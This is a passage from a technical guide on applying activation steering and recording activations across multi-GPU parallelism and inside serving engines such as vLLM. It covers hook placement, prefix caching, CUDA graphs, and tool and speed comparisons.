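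The layout can also change during a single answer. vLLM uses sequence parallelism only when the number of tokens reaches a configurable minimum, so it may split a long prompt but not the single tokens generated afterwards. Code that depends on positions should therefore check the layout on every call.

A few systems split the residual stream's d numbers across ranks. Korthikanti and colleagues name SageMaker and GSPMD, which divide activations this way throughout the network. In such a system, each rank would add only its own slice of v, and projecting onto u would require a sum across ranks.

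PyTorch's *Tensor Parallelism* (2025) uses DTensors, tensors that record their own layout. If a hook receives one, its `placements` attribute shows whether the value is a full copy (`Replicate`), a slice (`Shard`) or an unsummed part (`Partial`).

### Layer numbers in a pipeline

A block exists on only one pipeline stage, and its number there may differ from its number in the whole model. If four stages share 80 blocks equally, block 35 is on the second stage, where it may have the local number 15:

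local number = global number − number of blocks on earlier stages

Using a global block number as a local one causes an error if no stage has a local block with that number, as with block 35. But every stage has a local block 13, so a script that hooks "layer 13" on all of them would steer global blocks 13, 33, 53 and 73, and the user would see the combined effect of four edits.

Stages can have different sizes, so dividing the number of blocks by the number of stages is not always enough to find the offset. Some software keeps the global block numbers and puts placeholders where the other stages' blocks would be. A hook on a placeholder never runs, so the script should confirm that it has found the real block on one stage.

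A user can also accidentally add the vector twice at the boundary between stages. The output of block 19 and the input of block 20 are the same point in the network, but here they are on different GPUs. The user can add the vector on either side, but not both. Later stages receive the edited stream and need no hook.

### Heads and experts on one GPU

Unlike residual-stream steering, head-level steering usually requires adding the vector on only one tensor-parallel rank, because each attention head usually exists on only one. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads per block, so four ranks hold 16 each. To steer head 37, which is local head 5 on rank 2, the user adds the vector to that head's output on rank 2 alone, and the all-reduce carries the effect to every rank. If all four ranks edit their local head 5, the vector also reaches heads 5, 21 and 53.

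Keys and values can be an exception. The model has only eight key-value heads per block, so 16 ranks cannot each have their own. According to NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM*, the software copies the KV cache across GPUs in such cases. An edit to keys or values must then reach every copy the model uses, or it will affect only some of the query heads that share them.

Both rules apply to function vectors. Each rank can compute the contribution of its own heads, but the user has to add these contributions across ranks to get the full vector. The user then applies that vector by the rule for the residual stream.

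Expert parallelism doesn't change where to apply an ordinary steering vector. The router sends a token to experts on other GPUs, and the model adds their outputs to the token's residual stream on its original rank. The placement depends on how the software divides attention across GPUs. It often uses data parallelism for attention, with each rank or group handling different requests, so a hook on only one of them leaves the other requests unsteered.

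AWS's *Expert Parallelism (EP)* gives an example with eight ranks and 32 experts. Ranks 0–3 handle attention for one set of requests and ranks 4–7 for another, and each rank holds four experts. Steering a request in the second set requires adding the vector on ranks 4–7, regardless of which ranks hold the experts that process its tokens. If the software numbers the experts in order from 0, expert 17 is the second expert on rank 4. Editing that expert's output affects requests from both sets, because both can send tokens to it.

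Without expert parallelism, vLLM splits each expert's matrices across ranks, so each rank holds only a partial sum of the expert's output. To edit a single expert, v must therefore be added only once, because adding it on every rank would add it once per rank to the total. NVIDIA's software can also keep several copies of a busy expert, and every copy would need the edit.

A hook that communicates between ranks will hang the program if one rank waits to exchange activations and another never runs the hook. Data parallelism doesn't remove this risk in a mixture-of-experts model, because the ranks have to synchronise at the expert layers on every forward pass.

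### Devices and number formats

A vector saved from one GPU often ends up on the wrong device. PyTorch raises an error when code adds tensors on two different GPUs, so this problem is easy to notice. A mismatch in number format is less obvious, because adding a 32-bit vector to a 16-bit activation produces a 32-bit result, and the program may fail only later, at a matrix multiplication that requires 16-bit input.

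The user can avoid both problems by changing the earlier `make_hook` to add `edit.to(device=h.device, dtype=h.dtype)` instead of `edit`, where `h` is the activation the hook receives.

The weights are an unreliable guide to the data type and device of the activations. In a quantised model, the weights may use 4 or 8 bits while the activations use 16. A device map can also keep some weights in CPU memory or on disk until the model needs them.

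### Comparing one GPU with several

Running a small model from the same family on one GPU and then on several can show whether the distributed code makes the same edit. Comparing the generated text is a poor test, because tensor parallelism can change the text even without steering. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which the model sums its partial outputs, and that order affects rounding. In a format that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

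Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* by running Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems with 12 combinations of batch size and number of tensor-parallel GPUs, using fixed random seeds. On one of the two problem sets, all 12 combinations gave different answers to every problem. Across four models, the largest differences among the top five token probabilities averaged between 0.007 and 0.031. Splitting a model into pipeline stages doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the order of addition unchanged.

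A better test compares next-token scores on a fixed text in 32-bit precision. It needs four runs, with and without steering, on one GPU and on several. Qwen3-0.6B takes only 2.4 GB at this precision, and Hugging Face's *Tensor parallelism* uses it as an example of splitting a model in Transformers with `tp_plan="auto"`. This option cannot be combined with a device map.

The code below uses the adjusted hook and the `run` function from the earlier test for a new model, which returns the stream entering block L + 1 and the token scores. The user runs it once on one GPU and once with four ranks:

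```python
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
rank = int(os.environ.get("RANK", 0))
world = int(os.environ.get("WORLD_SIZE", 1))
v = torch.load("v.pt")                     # the same file for every rank

h0, plain = run(0 * v)
h1, steered = run(alpha * v)
edit = (alpha * v).to(h1)                  # match the device and format of h1
share = ((h1 - h0) @ edit / (edit @ edit)).mean()
print(rank, share.item())

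if rank == 0:
    torch.save((plain.cpu(), steered.cpu()), f"{world}_gpus.pt")
```

The printed number is the share of αv that reached the stream on each rank.

| Share | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| 1 on every rank | The edit is correct |
| About 4 on every rank | The hook adds the vector before the all-reduce |
| 1 on one rank, 0 on the others | Only one rank has the hook |
| 2 on every rank | Two hooks add the same vector |
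| 0 on every rank | The hook never runs or its result is discarded |

The saved scores then give three differences:

```python
plain1, steered1 = torch.load("1_gpus.pt")
plain4, steered4 = torch.load("4_gpus.pt")

rounding = (plain4 - plain1).abs().max()
mismatch = (steered4 - steered1).abs().max()
effect = (steered1 - plain1).abs().max()
```

The mismatch should be about as small as the rounding difference and much smaller than the effect of steering. If the rounding difference is already large, the fault is in how the software loads or splits the model. If only the mismatch is large, the fault is probably in the hook.

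A mixture-of-experts model can fail this comparison even when the hook is correct, because a tiny rounding difference may make the router choose a different expert. The share of αv is more informative for these models because the code measures it before the next router.

The small model should also use the same block code as the large one and a similar split. A test on a dense Qwen3 model does not cover the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts Qwen3, and a test with eight key-value heads on four GPUs cannot reveal an error that appears only when 16 GPUs need copies of those heads. The large model may not fit on one GPU for a full comparison, but the user can still print the share on every rank under tensor parallelism, or on the ranks that hold block L + 1 when the model is split into pipeline stages.

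## How does steering run inside fast serving software, and what does it cost?

A serving engine, such as vLLM, runs one model for many requests at once. In published tests, engines run roughly ten times as fast as ordinary Hugging Face code, and steering or recording activations reduces that speed by about a fifth or less when many requests run together. But several of the features that make an engine fast can break a hook, often without an error. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists paged attention, continuous batching, prefix caching and speculative decoding among vLLM's main features. Paged attention, which stores the KV cache in small pieces, matters only to methods that edit cached keys or values, but the other three can affect ordinary steering.

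### Mixed batches and divided streams

With continuous batching, the engine adds new requests to the batch as soon as others finish. One forward pass can contain a whole prompt from one user and single new tokens from several others. vLLM joins all these tokens into one long list with d numbers per token. A hook that adds αv to the whole list steers every user's request.

Suppose a single forward pass generates one token each for requests A and B and processes C's five-token prompt. The pass has seven rows, with boundaries at 0, 1, 2 and 7, so steering only C means editing rows 2–6. On the next pass, C has one row, which may be row 1 if A has finished, so the hook has to look up C's rows on every pass. Code written for Hugging Face models can also fail because `output[0]` is the first token instead of the first prompt.

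Many blocks in vLLM don't return the complete residual stream either. Its Llama code returns a pair, the MLP's output and the stream without that output. The next norm adds the two and normalises the sum in one GPU operation, which saves time. If the pair is (1, 2) and (3, 1), the stream is (4, 3), and hooks have these effects:

| Edit | Resulting stream |
| --- | --- |
| Add (1, 0) to either item | (5, 3) |
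| Add (1, 0) to both items | (6, 3) |
| Remove the first axis from the MLP's output only | (3, 3) |
| Remove the first axis from the sum | (0, 3) |

Fixed addition must change exactly one item, as the earlier `make_hook` does. Projection-based rules and recording both need the sum of the items. Code that saves only the first item records one MLP's output, not the residual stream. vLLM's compiler passes can also fuse neighbouring operations, so an intermediate value that a hook needs may no longer exist separately.

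### Caches that keep the effect of steering

The KV cache can preserve steering after the user removes the hook. If a hook steers the output of block 13 in a 32-block model while the model reads a prompt, the 18 blocks after it (14–31) compute their keys and values from the steered stream, and later tokens attend to them. Removing the hook halfway through an answer stops new edits but leaves the existing keys and values in the cache. If the user attaches the hook only after the model has read the prompt, the prompt stays unsteered. A strength calibrated with a steered prompt may not suit an unsteered one, or vice versa.

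Prefix caching extends the problem to other requests. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the engine reuses keys and values when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. It divides them into groups of tokens and computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each group from three things:

1. the hash of the previous group
2. the tokens in this group
3. extra values, such as the ID of a LoRA adapter (a small set of fine-tuned weights), hashes of images, and an optional salt

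The list has no entry for steering, so a steered and an unsteered request with the same text get the same hash. According to vLLM's documentation, prefix caching won't change the model's outputs. That is true only if the same tokens always produce the same keys and values, and steering breaks this assumption.

The engine caches only full groups of tokens, so with groups of 16 it stores keys and values for the first 96 tokens of a 100-token prompt. If an unsteered request runs first, a steered request with the same prompt reuses those keys and values, and the hook runs on only the last four tokens. In the reverse order, the unsteered control reuses steered keys and values. A sweep over steering strengths is especially vulnerable because it sends the same prompts repeatedly, so its results could depend on the order of the runs.

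The cache also covers generated text. If a user steers the first answer in a conversation and turns steering off for the second, the engine may reuse the values it cached for the first answer while steering was on, whereas ordinary code that recomputes the whole conversation would not.

The user can turn prefix caching off, but the engine must then recompute shared prompts, so a salt is usually better. vLLM includes the request's `cache_salt` in the hash of the first group, and every later hash depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts share no cached groups. vLLM offers salts to stop attackers from inferring other users' prompts from response times, but a salt such as `honesty-layer13-alpha4` also keeps requests with different steering settings from sharing cached results. Recording activations requires the same precaution, because a hook can't record tokens that the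 engine doesn't process.

### Prompt chunks and draft tokens

Engines often process a long prompt in chunks so that it doesn't delay other users' answers. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a prompt of 5,000 tokens takes three passes. If a hook protects the first token by skipping the first row of every pass, it skips tokens 0, 2,048 and 4,096. A hook that records the last row of each pass saves three activations, and only the third belongs to the end of the prompt. Adding a constant vector to every token still works. Edits at particular positions should use the position numbers that the engine supplies, not row numbers.

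Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. If the acceptance rule is exact, the output still follows the steered model's probabilities. But an unsteered draft model will probably predict the steered model's next tokens less accurately, which reduces the speedup. The hook also runs on proposed tokens that the large model rejects, so code that records activations has to discard the ones from those tokens.

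### Graphs that skip Python

Generating one token involves many short GPU operations, and starting each one separately takes time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) describes how vLLM records its graphs at start-up during a dummy forward pass. Replaying a graph repeats the recorded GPU operations but runs no Python, so a hook, which is a Python function, does not run during replay.

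If the user attaches the hook before the engine records the graph, the graph includes the vector addition. A hook attached afterwards does nothing during replay. Engines commonly use graphs for generation but not for prompts, according to *CoRun* (2026). A late hook could therefore steer the prompt but none of the generated tokens. The prompt's keys and values would still carry some of the effect, so the failure would look like a weak vector.

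In vLLM, setting `enforce_eager=True` turns graphs off and makes hooks run normally. The price is noticeably slower generation, as *Foundry* (2026) reports. The alternative is to build steering into the graph. A graph reuses the same memory addresses, and a Python number such as α becomes a constant in it, so changing α later has no effect. The hook must instead read the edit from a buffer that exists before the recording and that other code fills before each pass:

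```python
edit = torch.zeros(max_tokens, d, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device="cuda")

def hook(module, inputs, output):            # attach before the recording
    mlp_out, stream = output
    return mlp_out + edit[:len(mlp_out)], stream

def before_pass(starts, steered_requests):   # runs outside the graph
    edit.zero_()
    for i in steered_requests:
        edit[starts[i]:starts[i + 1]] = alpha * v
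```

`starts` holds the boundaries between requests. Unsteered requests and padding receive zeros. The engine adds padding when, for example, it runs 31 tokens with a graph recorded for 32. With up to 8,192 tokens per pass and a hidden size of 4,096, the buffer takes 67 MB. The sketch doesn't account for vLLM's compiler, which may ignore a hook that the user attaches after compilation.

Steering at a layer without such a hook requires recording the graphs again. *Breaking the Ice* found that recording time grows linearly with model size and with the number of batch sizes. A user who plans to search over layers can avoid repeated recordings by attaching a hook to every block at the start.

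### Quantised activations

Hooks work with quantised weights, but some quantisation schemes also convert each matrix's input to 8-bit integers, and a large steering vector can make that conversion less precise. Suppose the scheme divides the range up to the largest entry into 127 steps. If the largest entry is 12.7, each step is 0.1. If steering raises one entry to 127, each step becomes 1, and every entry below 0.5 rounds to zero.

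The normalization before the matrix doesn't prevent this, since it divides all the entries by the same number. A vector spread over many entries should do less damage than one of equal length concentrated in a few. Eight-bit floating-point formats are also less sensitive, because their steps are finer near zero. This is another reason to calibrate a vector on the version of the model it will steer.

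Comparing the engine's output with a reference run that uses ordinary hooks can expose most of the failures described so far. The user sends the engine the same steered request alone, among unsteered requests, and after an unsteered request with the same prompt. Each time, the probabilities for the first few generated tokens should match the reference to within rounding. Checking only the first token isn't enough, because it comes from the prompt pass, which may work even when steering is missing from the graphs.

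### How vLLM-lens works

*vLLM-lens* handles the bookkeeping for mixed batches. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user attaches steering vectors to the request, or asks for the residual stream at certain layers, through an extra field in the sampling parameters.
2. The plugin intercepts the call, installs PyTorch hooks if they aren't there yet, and sends the vectors to vLLM's worker processes, normally one per GPU.
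3. On each forward pass, the hook reads two items from vLLM's own records. `query_start_loc` gives the token boundaries, and `req_ids` shows which request each stretch of tokens belongs to.
4. The hook edits only the rows whose request asked for steering. It does this on every tensor-parallel rank but records activations on one.
5. The plugin moves recorded activations to CPU memory and compresses them without loss.
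6. When the answer is finished, the plugin collects the activations, removes those for surplus tokens that vLLM computed past the end, and returns the rest with the text.

Each vector comes with a list of layers, a scale and, if needed, a list of positions. An option called `norm_match` presumably scales the vector to the length of the activation, which would help with differences in activation size between models. Requests in the same batch can use different vectors, so a user can run several strengths together. The plugin also works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The plugin reads and edits only the residual stream, and any other hook requires changing its source code.

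### How fast is vLLM-lens?

vLLM-lens's developers timed the plugin on OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. They generated 1,000 completions to prompts from the Alpaca dataset on one GPU and recorded every token's activations at one layer. vLLM-lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which recorded nothing.

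Most of the advantage over Transformers therefore comes from vLLM itself. If "20% slower" means 20% more time, plain vLLM would be nearly ten times faster than Transformers here. The plugin uses PyTorch hooks, so it may not be able to use CUDA graphs, which could explain part of its overhead. Copying activations to CPU memory could explain another part, but steering alone wouldn't need those copies.

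The comparison favors vLLM-lens in some ways. Its developers ran the tests on the cluster where they had tuned their own software. For Transformers and TransformerLens, they started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the batch fitted in memory, while vLLM adjusts its batches continuously. The gaps are too large for tuning alone to explain, but a different machine or better batch sizes could change them.

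A second test measured how long three lie-detection probes took on 371 role-playing examples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column shows the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Machines | Pipeline stages × tensor-parallel ranks | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 1 × 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 1 | 1 × 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
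| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 5 | 5 × 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

Reading activations from a trillion-parameter model took less than five minutes, which makes repeated experiments practical for anyone with 16 such GPUs. Parameter count predicts run time poorly. GPT-OSS-120B finished as quickly as Gemma, helped by twice as many GPUs and by using only a few of its experts for each token. The table includes no competing tool because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory in this setting. Neither test steered a model, so they do not show whether a vector works as well in a trillion-parameter model as in a small one.

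### vLLM Hook, nnsight and EasySteer

vLLM Hook, from IBM, has a different answer to the problem of graphs. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a version that builds steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. It can also use ordinary PyTorch hooks, but those run only with graphs turned off. A configuration file sets the steering method, layers, strength and vector, and each request can override these settings. It works both in a script and through `vllm serve`, the command that starts a server. Besides steering, the plugin can record hidden states and attention queries and keys. Ko and colleagues claim only a small slowdown during generation, and they advise keeping the number of hooks low.

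The published timings come from the previous version. A slide in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) appears to show 2.672 seconds for plain vLLM on Phi-3-mini, 2.712 seconds with steering, and 25.122 seconds for steering with Hugging Face code. That would make steering with the plugin 1.5% slower than plain vLLM and about nine times faster than the Hugging Face version. These timings come from one small demonstration by the tool's developers, and the slide's layout makes it somewhat unclear which number belongs to which bar.

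nnsight lets the user write the edit as ordinary Python. Version 0.8.4 of *nnsight*, from November 2026, includes a wrapper for vLLM, and the library can also run the same code remotely on models that the user can't host. Its access to every module makes it the better choice for a new kind of intervention, whereas vLLM-lens is simpler for adding a vector to the residual stream.

The speed comparison with nnsight is out of date. In the OPT-30B test, vLLM-lens was 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version in nnsight 0.6.3. Its developers attributed most of the gap to problems that a pending update addressed. In a provisional test with that update, the two were equally fast on one GPU, and nnsight was 1.9 times slower on four. They also listed pipeline parallelism as missing from nnsight's vLLM version, though this may have changed in the current release.

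*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that compared steering with prompting) also builds on vLLM. It keeps a list of the class names of decoder blocks and wraps every matching block as the model loads. A new architecture should therefore need little more than a new name on the list, provided the software can interpret what the new blocks return. EasySteer offers the finest control over when to steer. Users can limit a vector to certain tokens or positions, or to the prompt or the answer. They can also apply several vectors to one request and, where these overlap, choose whether to add them or give one priority.

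| Tool | How the user specifies an edit | How it reaches the activations | Main attraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM-lens | Vectors attached to each request | PyTorch hooks | Large models on several machines |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Configuration file, with settings per request | Operations inside CUDA graphs, or PyTorch hooks | Keeps CUDA graphs |
| nnsight 0.8.4 | Python code | Runs the code during the forward pass | Access to any internal value |
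| EasySteer | Vector settings for each request | Wrappers around decoder blocks | Triggers and combinations of vectors |

### What steering costs in speed and memory

EasySteer has the most detailed measurements of how much steering itself slows generation. Xu and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers on maths problems, using one A6000 GPU. All the steering vectors contained only zeros, so every run produced answers of the same length. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the model generated with steering than with plain vLLM.

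| Steering | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector at one layer | 10% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| One vector at all layers | 12% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 19% | 9% | 34% | 23% |

The paper describes the overhead as minimal, which is fair for large batches of long answers but not for a single user with three vectors. The arithmetic can't cause the slowdown, because adding a vector at every layer takes only about 43,000 additions per token (28 layers × 1,536 numbers), while the model itself needs around 3 billion operations. With many requests, steering the first layer slows generation far more than steering the other 27. Most of the slowdown must come from fixed work, such as running the wrapper's code and checking which tokens to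 steer. A larger model spends longer on each pass, so the same fixed work should slow it by a smaller percentage.

EasySteer's speed-ups also depend on batching. For long answers, it generated 22.3 times as many tokens per second as repeng, an older steering library, when both processed many requests together. With one request, it generated only 1.6 times as many. A researcher who steers one prompt at a time therefore gains much less from a serving engine than one who batches many.

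Zero vectors make the timings comparable, but a real vector can change the length of the answer, which can affect the total time more than the overhead does. Xu and colleagues report that one vector meant to reduce overthinking cut the number of tokens by 40%. An engine that generates 12% fewer tokens per second but writes 40% fewer tokens finishes in about 68% of the original time. A vector that makes answers longer adds to the slowdown.

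A steering vector takes up negligible memory. *On representation steering* estimates its size at 0.02% of the KV cache for a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context. Even this seems too high, because the example counts only 64 numbers each for a layer's keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, while the cache stores 65,536 for every token. One vector takes as much memory as a sixteenth of one token's cache, and separate vectors for all 32 layers take as much as two tokens.

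### The DeepSpeed preprint and activation storage

Recording takes far more memory than steering. The earlier figure of about 2 GB for Llama 3.1 70B comes from Desai and colleagues, whose preprint from April 2026 describes a system for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 built on Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. They calculate it as follows:

1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers ≈ 983 million numbers

At two bytes per value, this takes 1.97 GB. Saving the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream triples that to 5.9 GB.

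The preprint's best-known figure, a 41-fold speed-up, is for the logit lens, not for steering. The baseline runs the model again for every layer and generates 0.6 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 25 for the new system. Much of the ratio reflects how slow the baseline is, though saving activations in a single pass is clearly better. Desai and colleagues also write that steering does not reduce speed, but none of their tables compares speed with and without it.

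The preprint's numbers have other problems besides the leftover note about dummy values and the steering results for layers 35 and 62 of a 32-layer model. The abstract gives 20–100 tokens per second, but the tables show only 17–29. For 1,500 tokens on the 70B model, the text gives 75 seconds and a table gives 61.3, even though the same table lists a speed of 20 tokens per second, which implies 75 seconds. Until the researchers correct these inconsistencies, the storage calculation is more useful than the timings because anyone can check it.

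The same calculation shows why it pays to decide what to save before a large run. For 1,000 answers of 1,500 tokens each from the 70B model, the choices differ by a factor of several hundred thousand:

| What the user saves | Storage |
| --- | --- |
| Every token at all 80 layers | 1.97 TB |
| Every token at one layer | 25 GB |
| The last token at all 80 layers | 1.3 GB |
| Running totals for positive and negative examples at all 80 layers, in 32 bits | 5 MB |

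A difference of means can be computed from running totals of the activations. Training a probe or running PCA on individual pairs normally requires the separate activations, but these fit easily on an ordinary disk if only one token per answer is saved.
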